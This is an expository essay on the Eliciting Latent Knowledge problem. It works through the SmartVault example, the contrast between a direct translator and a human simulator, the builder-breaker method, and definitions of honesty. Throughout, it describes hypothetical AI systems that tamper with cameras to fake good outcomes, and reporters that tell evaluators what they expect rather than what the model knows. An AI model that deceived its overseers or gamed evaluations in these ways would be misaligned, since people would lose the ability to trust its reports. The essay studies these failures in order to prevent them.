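# Eliciting what a predictor knows when human evaluators know less

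## The problem of a predictor that knows more than its evaluators

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. A system that learns to forecast events may come to rely on facts that its human supervisors can't observe or check. The problem is how to train it to report those facts when the people grading its reports don't know them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu named the problem and gave its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on alignment theory.

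"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. It has a camera and many actuators, which can combine in complicated ways to stop a robber. The owner can watch the room but can't operate the actuators well enough, so an AI system operates them. The system is built around a predictor, a trained model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge whether the forecast footage looks good, and another model learns to predict their judgments. The system then searches through many action sequences, and the vault executes the one with the best predicted judgment.

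Judging a plan by its camera footage lets a person see that a diamond is on its pedestal without following the long string of commands that kept it there. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false image, can produce the same footage and earn the same score as a plan that protects it. If faking the footage is easier than stopping a skilled robber, the search will tend to find a plan that fakes it. A comment under *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the 2021 report, describes this as partial observability: the labeller can't tell good states of the world from bad states that look good, and observations may be easier to control than the rest of the world.

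In Scott Alexander's retelling, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. Alexander points out that the thief has not outwitted the AI. It might easily be able to stop him, but it was rewarded in training for pictures of a diamond, and the photograph is one.

More cameras would help, perhaps including some that watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are sensible but don't want to depend on them, because sensors that work against one system may fail against a more sophisticated one. An owner who keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is also in a somewhat unstable position. Christiano and colleagues also don't count on everyone declining to build systems that choose incomprehensible plans by their forecast results. If that approach turns out to work very well, somebody will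 probably use it.

Their alternative is to ask the system whether the footage shows what is actually happening in the room. If the answer is no, the owner can discard the plan without understanding how the tampering works. A reporter, which is a part added to the system, uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language. In the simplest design, the reporter is a second output attached to the same network, so it shares all the computation the predictor uses to interpret the situation. The training signal for the reporter comes from an evaluator, which can be a person, a person with AI assistance, or some procedure that judges answers. Latent knowledge is whatever the predictor's computation relies on that evaluators can neither observe nor check.

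### Why the forecast depends on the tampering

All this assumes that the predictor "knows" about the tampering in some useful sense. The argument that it does starts from the accuracy of its forecasts, and a small Bayes net illustrates the argument. A Bayes net is a world model, an internal picture of how things work, made of variables connected by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first, and each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it.

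Four variables will do for the vault: the action sequence A, whether the camera is intact (C), whether the diamond is present (D), and what the picture shows (V). Arrows run from A to C and to D, because actions can damage the camera or move the diamond. Arrows run from C and from D to V. So, for a given action,

P(C, D, V | A) = P(C | A) × P(D | A) × P(V | C, D).

Let an intact camera show a diamond exactly when one is there, and let a hacked camera show a diamond no matter what, because someone has looped old footage. The chance that the picture shows a diamond is then

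P(V = diamond | A) = P(C = hacked | A) + P(C = intact | A) × P(D = present | A).

If an action sequence leaves the camera intact with probability 0.02 and the diamond in place with probability 0.05, the formula gives a probability of 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 0.98, that the footage will show a diamond. A predictor whose net lacked the camera variable would treat every picture as faithful and put that probability at 0.05. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the observed outcome. If the footage shows a diamond, the penalty is about 0.02 for the first forecast and 3 for the second. Over many such cases, training strongly favours a predictor in which something represents the camera's state, as C does.

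Christiano and colleagues make the same point without the arithmetic, arguing that if the predictor forecasts a diamond on screen because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must show up somehow in the probabilities it computes. Nothing guarantees that it will show up as a separate variable that humans have a name for. They also offer informal criteria, rather than a definition, for when a model counts as knowing something.

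The small net also shows a limit of the argument. Once the camera is hacked, V no longer depends on D, so a predictor that computes only what its forecast requires must represent the tampering but may not represent where the diamond is. *Is ELK enough?* raises a similar difficulty for "lazy" predictors, using the example of a plan that builds a second AI, which might later tamper with the sensors. The predictor may have no variable for the eventual deception, so evaluators would have to ask instead whether the plan builds an AI capable of it. With a subtler plan, they could have to ask about a still earlier step. Even a perfect reporter can only report what the predictor has computed, so evaluators have reason to ask whether the camera is faithful as well as where the diamond is.

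### The direct translator and the human simulator

Evaluators have their own world model. Suppose it contains the same four variables but different probabilities, because the evaluators don't understand what some of the action sequences do. This difference is the knowledge gap. A reporter could then answer "Is the diamond in the room?" in two different ways.

A direct translator takes what the predictor has inferred about C and D and expresses it in the evaluators' concepts. A human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, applies the evaluators' own reasoning to them and states what an evaluator would conclude. Its answer therefore uses nothing the predictor has inferred about the camera.

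Consider two plans, both of which end with a diamond on the screen. In one, a steel shutter drops and the robber goes home. In the other, the action sequence exploits a flaw in the camera that no evaluator has heard of, and the diamond leaves the building. Before seeing the outcome, the evaluators give the diamond a 90% chance of staying put under either plan, and the camera a 99.9% chance of surviving. The predictor gives the diamond 99% under the shutter plan and 5% under the other. Bayes' rule then gives these figures once the picture is in:

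| | Shutter plan | Camera exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor's prior that the camera stays intact | 99.9% | 2% |
| Evaluators' prior that the camera stays intact | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Predictor's probability that the diamond is present, given the picture | above 99.9% | about 5% |
| Evaluators' probability that the diamond is present, given the picture | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| Direct translator's answer | Yes | No |
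| Human simulator's answer | Yes | Yes |

The two reporters give the same answers under the shutter plan but different answers under the exploit, where the human simulator gives the answer the owner would have reached from the screen. A search that relies on the human simulator therefore still rewards plans that fake the picture. Both reporters earn the same score on any set of examples that evaluators judge correctly, so training on those examples doesn't determine which reporter it produces.

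Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a reason why a network might learn to be a human simulator. Any reporter that speaks to people in their own concepts needs a good model of those concepts, and it can also use that model to carry out human inference.

Direct translation was trivial in this example because both nets had the same variables, which won't be true in general. Christiano and colleagues imagine evaluators with one variable for the diamond's location, whose values include "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a separate variable for what occupies each point in space. A translator can still search the points for the diamond and check which of the evaluators' options covers that spot. This mapping is a function from the predictor's variables to the human ones. It is much harder to determine how complicated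 that function might get and whether it always exists. An ontology mismatch occurs when the predictor's world model has no parts that plainly correspond to human concepts, and the 2021 report treats that case as the crucial sub-problem.

### Inaccessible information

Christiano was already working towards this in 2020, when he wrote about what he called inaccessible information. His example was a model that is very good at predicting what Alice will say next. Its predictions are easy to check by waiting until she speaks. To make them, the model may build a detailed representation of her thoughts. Yet it has no way to answer "What is Alice thinking?", and if it produced an answer, nobody could check it.

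Christiano defined accessible information as the smallest set closed under two operations. Direct checking adds any fact that a person can verify with the help of other accessible facts. Transfer adds a fact if the simplest model that outputs some accessible fact also outputs this one correctly. For instance, a model that learns to forecast tomorrow might also forecast next month, though he called this sort of transfer dicey. Everything outside the set is inaccessible. What a bank statement or a computer screen shows is accessible, but how much money a person really has, or whether somebody has broken into the computer, may not be.

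Alice's thoughts fail both tests. Nobody can observe them, and a model of her speech doesn't describe them in words unless it is trained to. Christiano worried that if the trainer has nothing better to reward than plausible and consistent answers about Alice's thoughts, the model might instead learn to work out which answer would please the trainer most. This policy may be simpler to learn than translating the model's picture of Alice into English, and it scores at least as high once the model understands the trainer well enough. The human simulator in the 2021 report is closely related to this policy.

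Christiano thought that people who did without inaccessible facts would be at a severe disadvantage. He compared them to a company that steers only by metrics it can verify in quick experiments. The company would let whatever it couldn't measure deteriorate, so its code would become unmaintainable, it would lose its customers' goodwill and it would get into trouble with regulators. An AI system that pursued a measurable goal using everything it had worked out could outcompete people who acted only on what they could check.

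### The builder, the breaker and the worst case

The vault's hacked camera also has a precedent in *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021). Christiano describes his work as alternating between proposing a plausible alignment algorithm and looking for a plausible story about how it fails. The first algorithm he discusses is essentially the vault's: a model predicts what cameras will show, people rate the predictions, and a search looks for plans that rate well. In the failure story, a plan gains influence in ways that are obvious to the model but invisible to people, then uses it to make the cameras show a convincing fiction. He tests the story by adding detail. For example, the system might change some configuration files to open a security hole that nobody understands, and send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker.

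Adding detail can also rule out a story. To break a later proposal, Christiano imagined a predictor that simulates the world at the level of atoms. This turned out to be impossible, because the computer running the simulation would have to be part of what it simulates. He then found that the proposal also failed in a milder version of the story, where the predictor's concepts are only somewhat lower-level than ours or just alien, and he went back to looking for a better proposal.

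The 2021 report turns this routine into a game between two players. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that world, and the breaker then describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead. For the vault, the builder first proposes training on questions that people can answer with confidence. The breaker supposes that the predictor and the evaluators reason with different Bayes nets. The builder then names the direct translator as the good reporter, and the breaker names the human simulator as the bad one. The builder may ask for more detail, or object that the case is incoherent or that training would favour the good reporter after all. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new method. Christiano and colleagues hope the game ends either with a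 method that holds up on paper and so deserves experiments, or with a case that defeats every method they can think of and weakens the intuition that ELK should be possible.

The breaker needs only one plausible case, however unlikely, to defeat a method. Because of this worst-case standard, the report spends a long time on Bayes nets even though no one expects a neural network to be one. A real network will be a mess of heuristics and partial models, but inference in a Bayes net is a coherent way to reason about at least some of the world, so a method has to handle it. The report assumes that messiness won't make honest reporting any easier. In *My research methodology*, Christiano adds that he hasn't seen an alignment scheme that works because a model is complicated, and that a scheme that can't handle simple cognition is unlikely to handle complex cognition.

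The main reason in the 2021 report for holding a method to this bar is the fear that a method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people may work well up to roughly human level and break down soon after, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. The other reason is convenience, which I think deserves as much weight.

Finding one way a method can fail takes far less time than building it and measuring how it behaves, and the players can work with toy cases simple enough to reason about. In *My research methodology*, Christiano put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He gave perhaps even odds in the 2021 report that a worst-case solution to ELK exists.

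Critics of the standard mostly grant that a human simulator is possible, but dispute how much follows from that. They argue that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its training error, isn't searching for a dishonest reporter, so we should ask how often training produces one. In the vault example, the search over actions does look for good-looking pictures, and will find a rare fake if one exists. The reporter's training has no such aim, so the frequency of bad outcomes seems the better question there, at least until someone shows that training favours them.

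The same critics would rather investigate that question with experiments. Deep networks generalise well in ways that theory doesn't explain, and they may have structure that makes honest reporting easy to learn. A builder who treats every counterexample as fatal can end up with a strange, convoluted method designed to avoid dangers that a few experiments might have ruled out. ARC concedes part of this on its website, where it says its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. Defenders reply that the builder can answer a counterexample with an experiment, but that results from today's networks may not hold for much more capable ones.

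Others hope to avoid the hard version of the problem. They would train only weaker systems, on tasks that break down into pieces people can judge, and use those systems to help solve alignment before ELK becomes pressing. Christiano wanted theory and experiment to proceed in parallel. He thought there was about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming, in which case only empirical work would matter.

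ARC has since worked on average cases as well. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview by one ARC researcher, describes methods that estimate a network's behaviour from its weights and are meant to do at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks. Trained networks aren't random, so ARC hopes to describe the structure that training has put into a network well enough that the network is a typical case given the description. In the worst case, the finished weights could hide that structure completely, as obfuscated code can, so ARC plans to watch the structure form during training. According to the overview, ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning a worst case into an average one.

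## Choosing questions with clear answers and deciding what counts as failure

Evaluators can check some of a predictor's answers even if it knows far more than they do. They would have to take the rest on trust, and they need a way to elicit latent knowledge only for those. Anyone who plans to question a predictor should therefore first sort the questions by whether evaluators can check the answers.

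### Answers that evaluators can check without understanding them

Mathematical proof is the clearest case. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI system. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Nobody could read that much in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

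The formal statement of the hypothesis comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, some written by third parties and in different programming languages, accepted the proof. They ran on an inert export, so any malicious code in the source files could not affect them.

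Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he ran the checks himself and found no errors in any of the 175,187 files. Two days after the release, the guide to the proof he was writing for human readers was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it didn't prove. Mathematicians could be sure of the theorem well before they could fully explain why it holds.

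Even when Lean checks the proof, evaluators still have to read the statement being proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes the statement as written. The statement still compiles, although no proof of it would. Of 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. Reading a statement can also take a long time. One formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

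Anyone can understand the question "Is the diamond still there?", but no checker exists for the answer. A computer could confirm every multiplication in the predictor's inference, but that would show only that the answer follows from the predictor's world model. To find out whether that model matches the vault, someone has to look at the vault, and the owner does that through the camera.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a variable observable for someone who has direct access to it and latent for everyone else. Better instruments can make a latent variable observable. Astronomers inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. But access to the same data doesn't always help. A drone's operator may receive the same laser scans as its AI system and be unable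 to interpret them. The shapes of the objects around the drone are latent for both, but the AI system can guess them much better.

### Narrow elicitation

Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to narrow elicitation. This means getting right answers to questions that evaluators can't check, but that people already understand and that would have an unambiguous answer for someone who knew what was going on. The reporter doesn't have to teach anyone new concepts or settle matters of definition. Important events may still take place that people have no way to ask about.

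Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that this is enough for safety. If AI systems can keep people safe and leave them room to become wiser, people can put off the hard questions about what they want. Simple questions, such as whether a healthy neighbour is alive, stay easy to answer as long as things go well. So if it becomes unclear whether people are alive or well, something has already gone wrong.

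Christiano and colleagues sketch how an AI system could act on plain answers alone. A person looks at the futures the system is considering and judges only simple facts about the next 24 hours, such as whether they ate and whether anyone hurt them. They then choose the future version of themselves that they would most like to decide what happens next. That version chooses a successor in the same way, and so on through many steps. The system acts on its prediction of what the last version would want. Small errors could add up along the chain. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, since they choose every day what sort of person to become tomorrow.

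The sketch handles manipulation less well when it leaves no visible trace. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants the world full of paperclips picks a ten-second advertisement for one viewer, who five years later decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Someone inspecting any day in between would have found nothing wrong. A narrow reporter wouldn't warn anyone, because it can't distinguish a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand from ordinary noise.

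The proposed remedy is to compare many futures in which the viewer saw some other advertisement. If these all looked equally good beforehand, and the viewer ends up indifferent to paperclips in nearly all of them, the odd conclusion that paperclips matter should count for little. But averaging can mislead too. If most possible atmospheres slowly drove people mad, an average over atmospheres would favour madness. Christiano and colleagues would add a presumption in favour of the conditions people are adapted to, but they leave most of the details open.

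So the claim that narrow answers suffice depends on a second idea that is much less developed than the first. The case for starting with narrow questions doesn't depend on that second idea, because a training method that answers the question about the diamond incorrectly is unlikely to do better with a question about human flourishing.

### The wanted answer in border cases

A narrow question usually assumes a story about causes. When people look safe on camera, evaluators assume that the people are safe, that they went on with their lives, and that working cameras recorded them. Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to distinguish this story from others that would produce the same footage, such as a camera aimed at a moving picture, or actors trained to look happy. In each of these alternatives, somebody did extra work to make things look normal. The reporter needn't explain that work,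 and may even attribute the footage to chance, as long as it doesn't confirm the normal story.

Suppose an AI system describes the world as constantly changing fields and has no notion of a lasting object. Someone asks it whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. If nobody has touched the chair, the right answer is yes. If somebody has since swapped it for an identical-looking replacement, it is plainly wrong to answer that it's the same chair and nothing has happened to it. If somebody has instead replaced it piece by piece, philosophers can argue about whether it's the same chair, but it is still wrong to say that nothing has happened to it.

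Next, Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says seven. Tiny machines in his brain nudged a neuron, and without them he would have picked another number. "Randomness" is an acceptable explanation here, because people had no better one for the choice. Then she asks him for the capital of France and he says Paris. The usual explanation is that he learned this and is reporting what he remembers. If a machine has taken over that part of his brain and computes the answer, a reporter that says he learned it in school has failed.

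In the least comfortable example, the AI system knows that viruses cause flu, while its evaluators blame bad air, which they call miasma. Suppose ten guests fall ill after a party. Christiano and colleagues would like the reporter to say that miasma was present, since the evaluators use the word for whatever makes people fall ill together. If someone had poisoned the guests one by one, the reporter should say there was none. But the evaluators' concept is so vague that Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count a wrong answer as a serious failure. Even the answer they want could do harm, since an evaluator who hears "miasma" may open a window instead of keeping the sick apart.

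When it becomes unclear in this way whether a concept applies, evaluators can often do better by asking about an earlier cause. If an AI system assembles something like a strawberry out of atoms, it may be unclear whether the result is a strawberry. Evaluators can ask a clearer question, such as whether somebody picked it from a plant that grew from a seed. They can then keep asking about that plant and its ancestors until they reach one that existed before the AI system did anything strange.

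### The problem statement and what it is to know

The formal statement of ELK starts from an ordinary system, which Christiano and colleagues call the unaligned benchmark. It consists of an architecture M_θ with adjustable parameters θ, a loss function ℒ(M_θ) that measures its errors, and an algorithm that finds parameters θ* with a low loss. A solution supplies a modified architecture, which has the same inputs and outputs but can also answer a question Q in ordinary language after producing its other outputs. It also supplies a way to train the new model with a similar amount of computation. The trained model has to meet these conditions:

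1. It runs in about the same time as M_θ*.
2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss is about the same as that of M_θ*.
3. When somebody asks Q, it gives an answer A that it does not unambiguously "know" to be worse than another answer A′.

The first two conditions make the method competitive, meaning that nobody has to give up much speed or accuracy to get honest answers. Under the third, a reporter has not failed if it gives a false answer because the predictor never worked out the truth.

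The informal criteria for "know" are meant for judging a breaker's cases. A case that clearly meets all of them is strong evidence that the model knew A′ was better:

1. The question is unambiguously about something in the world, call it Z, both in this case and in the training examples.
2. A and A′ are very different answers.
3. Z has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
4. The model understands how people use the relevant words, and would answer correctly where people can judge Z correctly, if doing so lowered its loss.
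5. Z matters to the model's original task, so that the best output depends on it.
6. Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks Z, and this causes the model to have a lower loss.
7. In this case the model's output earns a much lower loss than it would if A were the better answer, and it does so because of that same feature.

The small Bayes net for the vault illustrates the last criterion. Let Z be the state of the camera under the camera exploit. The camera is hacked, the footage shows a diamond, and the penalty is about 0.02. If the camera had been intact, the footage would most likely have shown an empty pedestal. The predictor gave that outcome a probability of only 0.019, so the penalty would have been about 4. The accurate forecast depended on the camera being hacked, so the criterion holds.

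Let Z be whether the diamond is present. When the camera is hacked, the penalty is 0.02 whether or not the diamond is there, so the seventh criterion fails. The criteria aren't necessary conditions, so the predictor may still know that the diamond is gone, and in this net it has a variable for the diamond's presence. But a breaker who wants an undeniable failure would do better to ask about the camera.

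### Honest answers and true answers

A reporter can be wrong without hiding anything, so a test for honesty has to separate mistakes from concealment. Friedl and colleagues do this with causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for a system's decisions and its reward. One diagram, M*, describes the world as it is. Another, Mᴬ, describes the world as the system believes it to be. An answer "Y = y" is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if y is the most probable value of Y in the system's own model, given what it observes:

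Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible value ŷ, with both probabilities taken from Mᴬ.

Their example is a football referee who has to rule on offside and relies on linesmen. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and he repeats one of their rare mistakes, he is honest but not truthful. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. He is also honest but not truthful. The first referee lacked information, while the second had it but didn't use it because his model of the linesmen was false.

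Once both faults are removed, honesty and truthfulness coincide by their Theorem 4.1, provided the system meets two conditions. It must be "in a position to correctly guess" Y, which means that its observations, given a correct model of the world, are enough to single out the true value. It must also be capable enough. The proof uses an earlier result by Richens and Everitt that a system's model of the world gets closer to the true one as the system gets closer to choosing the best policy under every change in its environment. The true model gives the right answer probability 1, so a sufficiently capable system's own model gives that answer a probability above one half, and its best guess is always right.

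The theorem covers almost all environments in which the best policy changes with the circumstances and the system's answer affects only its reward. The vault fits the second requirement poorly, because the reporter's answer decides whether the owner carries out the plan. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system's model has the same variables as the world, which excludes ontology mismatch. Forecasts rarely meet the information condition. For example, the diamond survives 5% of the time under the camera exploit, so the honest answer "No" would be wrong about once in twenty tries, however capable the predictor is.

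Where evaluators know the truth, training can reward honest answers by rewarding true ones, even though an honest answer is sometimes wrong. If a referee is paid for each call that an infallible video review confirms, he does best by giving his best guess. This argument doesn't cover questions evaluators can't check, where Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on answers alone can't guarantee honesty.

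Their definition also hides differences in probability that the owner would want to know about, since a 5% chance and a 45% chance that the diamond survives both give "No". They chose best guesses partly because today's language models usually assert things without giving probabilities. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead call a predictor honest if its probabilities are calibrated, fair and non-strategic (the effects of an answer play no part in choosing it). Such a predictor can still be mistaken, but this probability-based standard seems more useful for comparing plans.

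### Whether there are beliefs to report

All these definitions assume that the system has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, take seriously the possibility that large language models have none. Some sceptics argue that a language model can't know anything because it only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses the goal of training with how the trained system achieves it. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, and they came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce.

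Finding out what a particular model believes is harder. An economist can pay people in a way that rewards honest reports of their beliefs. Someone who announces a probability x for a claim receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Their expected payment is highest when x is the probability they actually assign to the claim. A language model can't receive the money, and it's unclear whether it would care. The scheme also requires somebody to find out whether the claim was true, which evaluators can't do for latent facts.

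Researchers can look inside a model and alter what they find, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, and judge any candidate by four standards: accuracy (it is right where the model can be expected to know), coherence (it fits together logically), uniformity (it works the same way across subjects) and use (it helps produce the output). A representation can meet these standards to varying degrees. If nothing in a model meets them, Herrmann and Levinstein think it would probably not be useful to speak of the model's beliefs.

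Christiano and colleagues respond to such worries by arguing that research can go ahead without a definition of knowledge. Every method they had examined failed in some case where people could recognise that the model plainly knew better. They think that if researchers ever have to argue about whether the AI system "really knew", they will already have made a lot of progress.

This works well when the breaker invents the predictor and can stipulate what each variable represents. It is less helpful to someone who has a trained network and a suspicious answer, because they must discover what the network represents before calling anything a clear failure. For that they need something like Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, two of which, accuracy and use, closely resemble the sixth criterion for knowledge.

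### When the planner knows more than the predictor

Under the third condition, a reporter's wrong answer doesn't count as a failure if the predictor doesn't know the right one, so it matters which part of the system is being questioned. *Is ELK enough?* describes a lazy predictor with only one variable for the diamond. Once a plan has permanently tampered with every sensor, this predictor might reuse that variable for the diamond on the screen. A perfect direct translator would then read the variable and answer "Yes" even while a thief was stealing the real diamond.

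A commenter under the post asked how this could lead to disaster, since an AI system can't plot using facts it doesn't have. The post's author replied that the predictor might lack the facts while the planner, the part that chooses the actions, had them. The commenter then described a design in which the predictor, planner and reporter are small outputs on one large shared network. Nearly all the planner's information would be available to the reporter, and developers could also feed the planner's activations and weights into the reporter. The author agreed that the examples wouldn't apply to such a system, but noted that the 2021 report doesn't require access to the planner.

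How much this matters depends on the planner. A blind search over action sequences may by chance find a plan that fools the predictor, but it has no knowledge of its own to elicit. A trained planner, however, may have reasons for each step that don't show in the finished plan. The same commenter compared this to plagiarism, which is easy to commit but hard to detect from the essay alone.

Giving the reporter access to both the predictor and the planner answers the objection only by making the planner's knowledge available. The reporter still has to learn to translate that knowledge, and a human simulator could ignore the planner just as it ignores the predictor. Evaluators who receive only a finished plan don't have even that access, and can only ask about earlier and earlier steps of the plan.

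## Training on the questions evaluators can answer

The first method most people would try is to train the reporter only on questions that evaluators can answer with confidence, and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. Christiano described this plan in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). Developers train one AI system both to do a job, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. For the second task they use questions that people can answer reliably. Suppose the system buys a stock because it expects a merger announcement, having inferred that executives of the two companies have been in talks for a month. When someone asks what is going on, it should mention both the announcement and the talks. It doesn't have to explain its decisions, but its answers should include anything it knows and uses for the job.

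Christiano and colleagues suggest letting a weak AI system operate the vault's actuators, so that people can tell exactly what happened from the video and the list of actions. The weak system may sometimes attack the camera, but only in obvious ways. Evaluators label these scenarios, and the reporter learns from the labels. Later, the owner asks the reporter the same questions about a much stronger system's plans, which no evaluator can follow.

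### Why honesty might or might not carry over

The case for optimism is that the predictor has already worked out what is happening, so the reporter only has to put the result into words. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that doing so is the most natural way to answer questions, in which case the reporter would use the same method on hard questions as on easy ones. After seven years of conversations with machine learning researchers, Christiano's impression was that a large fraction of those optimistic about alignment expected some version of this to work. Many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole project. Christiano differed from them mainly in method, because he wanted to find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem was hard.

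A reporter could fit the easy answers with a rule that has arbitrary exceptions, such as answering correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana". Christiano and colleagues don't worry about these reporters because ordinary precautions against overfitting, like stopping training early, would probably rule them out. The human simulator is a more serious concern because it has no arbitrary exceptions. It answers the way people did when they produced the labels, by looking at the footage and drawing conclusions.

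The two reporters have the same training loss on easy questions, so something other than the labels must determine which one training produces, and it could favour the wrong one. A system whose job involves people must already predict them, and it could reuse that machinery to predict their answers. It might have to build something new to translate its world model into English. Christiano's *A problem and three ideas* illustrates this worry with invented figures. If the world model takes a trillion bits to specify, translating from it might take another 10,000 bits, and predicting what people would say only 1,000. A learning process biased towards short descriptions would then produce the human simulator.

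Christiano and colleagues later considered it less important whether the reporter reuses the predictor's model of people. A reporter that models people from scratch might still be simpler than a translator, so preventing this reuse wouldn't solve the problem. Changing how evaluators score answers wouldn't solve it either, because the reporter could still learn to give whatever answer scores best.

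### A count of each reporter's errors

An invented example shows what happens when some labels are wrong. For each scenario, evaluators ask only whether the footage shows what is really happening in the vault. In this example, the predictor always knows the answer, so the direct translator is always right.

The training set has 1,000 easy scenarios. If every label is right, both reporters match all 1,000. Now suppose that five of the scenarios were harder than they looked, because someone looped old footage and the evaluators mistakenly labelled it as genuine. The direct translator correctly says that the footage is fake, and training penalises it all five times. The human simulator repeats the evaluators' mistake and keeps its perfect score.

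The owner then uses the reporter on 200 hard scenarios, 40 of which involve covert tampering that no evaluator would detect.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 easy scenarios, perfect labels: mismatches with the labels | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 easy scenarios, five bad labels: mismatches with the labels | 5 | 0 |
| The same scenarios: wrong about the footage | 0 | 5 |
| 200 hard scenarios: wrong about the footage | 0 | 40 |
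| 200 hard scenarios: mismatches with evaluators' opinions | 40 | 0 |

The human simulator answers correctly in 80% of the hard scenarios, but it misses all 40 cases that the owner needed to hear about. Adding the hard scenarios to the training set with evaluators' labels would make things worse, because the direct translator would then appear to be wrong on a fifth of them.

Why the labels are wrong matters as much as how many are wrong. If the evaluators had understood all 1,000 scenarios but pressed the wrong button five times at random, neither reporter could have predicted the slips, so both would have five mismatches and still be tied. Friedl and colleagues likewise distinguish noisy mistakes, which may leave the incentive for honesty intact, from systematic ones, which a system can learn to predict and exploit.

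Research on models that learn from weaker supervisors supports this. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels. Such a student inherits whichever of its supervisors' errors it can represent, and may filter out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds. The student's error is 3 in the first world and 6 in the second, only because the largest errors in the second lie in a direction the student can represent. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes other recent theory as showing that students inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows them to be corrected. A deep network isn't a linear student, but a predictor that models both cameras and people can presumably represent the mistake people make about a looped recording, so it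 seems unwise to count on it to filter that mistake out.

### How many bad labels a method can tolerate

Training can still select the direct translator despite five bad labels if something else favors it. Suppose each reporter gives 99% probability to its own answer, and training selects the reporter with the smallest sum of description length and logarithmic penalty, both in bits. Each bad label then adds log₂ 99, or about 6.6, more bits to the direct translator's total than to the human simulator's. Five bad labels add about 33 bits, so training still selects the direct translator if its description is more than about 33 bits shorter.

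If a better training method reversed Christiano's figures, the direct translator would take 9,000 fewer bits to describe than the human simulator, and a penalty of 33 bits would make no difference. But a million labels with the same error rate would include 5,000 bad ones, which would raise the penalty to about 33,000 bits and make the human simulator win. The human simulator wins once there are more than about 1,360 bad labels. *A problem and three ideas* makes the general point that even a small advantage in fitting the labels dominates in a large enough dataset.

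Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the same difficulty earlier, thought it would defeat this approach for sufficiently powerful AI, because the best way to predict which button a person pressed will always involve predicting that person. Christiano and colleagues are less worried about bad labels than about the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator. Even perfect labels wouldn't rule out the human simulator, so a new training method is probably necessary. If that method favours the direct translator when the labels are perfect, it will also work despite some errors, though nobody can say how many until the method is known.

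One of several proposals for staying within the margin is to make the loss more forgiving. If training rewards exact imitation, every quirk in how people phrase their answers gives the human simulator a small advantage. Evaluators could instead compare each answer with an alternative and penalise it only if it is unambiguously worse. This works less well for probabilities. If the reporter gave the diamond a 10% chance of staying and it stayed, a 90% forecast would have looked better, but it's hard to call the 10% forecast unambiguously wrong.

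A forgiving loss wouldn't help with the five looped recordings either, since the evaluators were confident about those. Christiano and colleagues would train an AI critic to point out ways an evaluator might be mistaken. An evaluator who becomes unsure can leave the scenario unlabelled. If that happens with all five, 995 correct labels remain and the reporters again fit the data equally well. Many false alarms are acceptable, as long as enough confident labels remain. Christiano and colleagues think the critic's task should be fairly easy for a system that can predict events, human judgements and the truth. But the developers still have to get the critic to report what it knows, and they face a version of the original problem if it learns to raise only doubts that evaluators would have thought of themselves.

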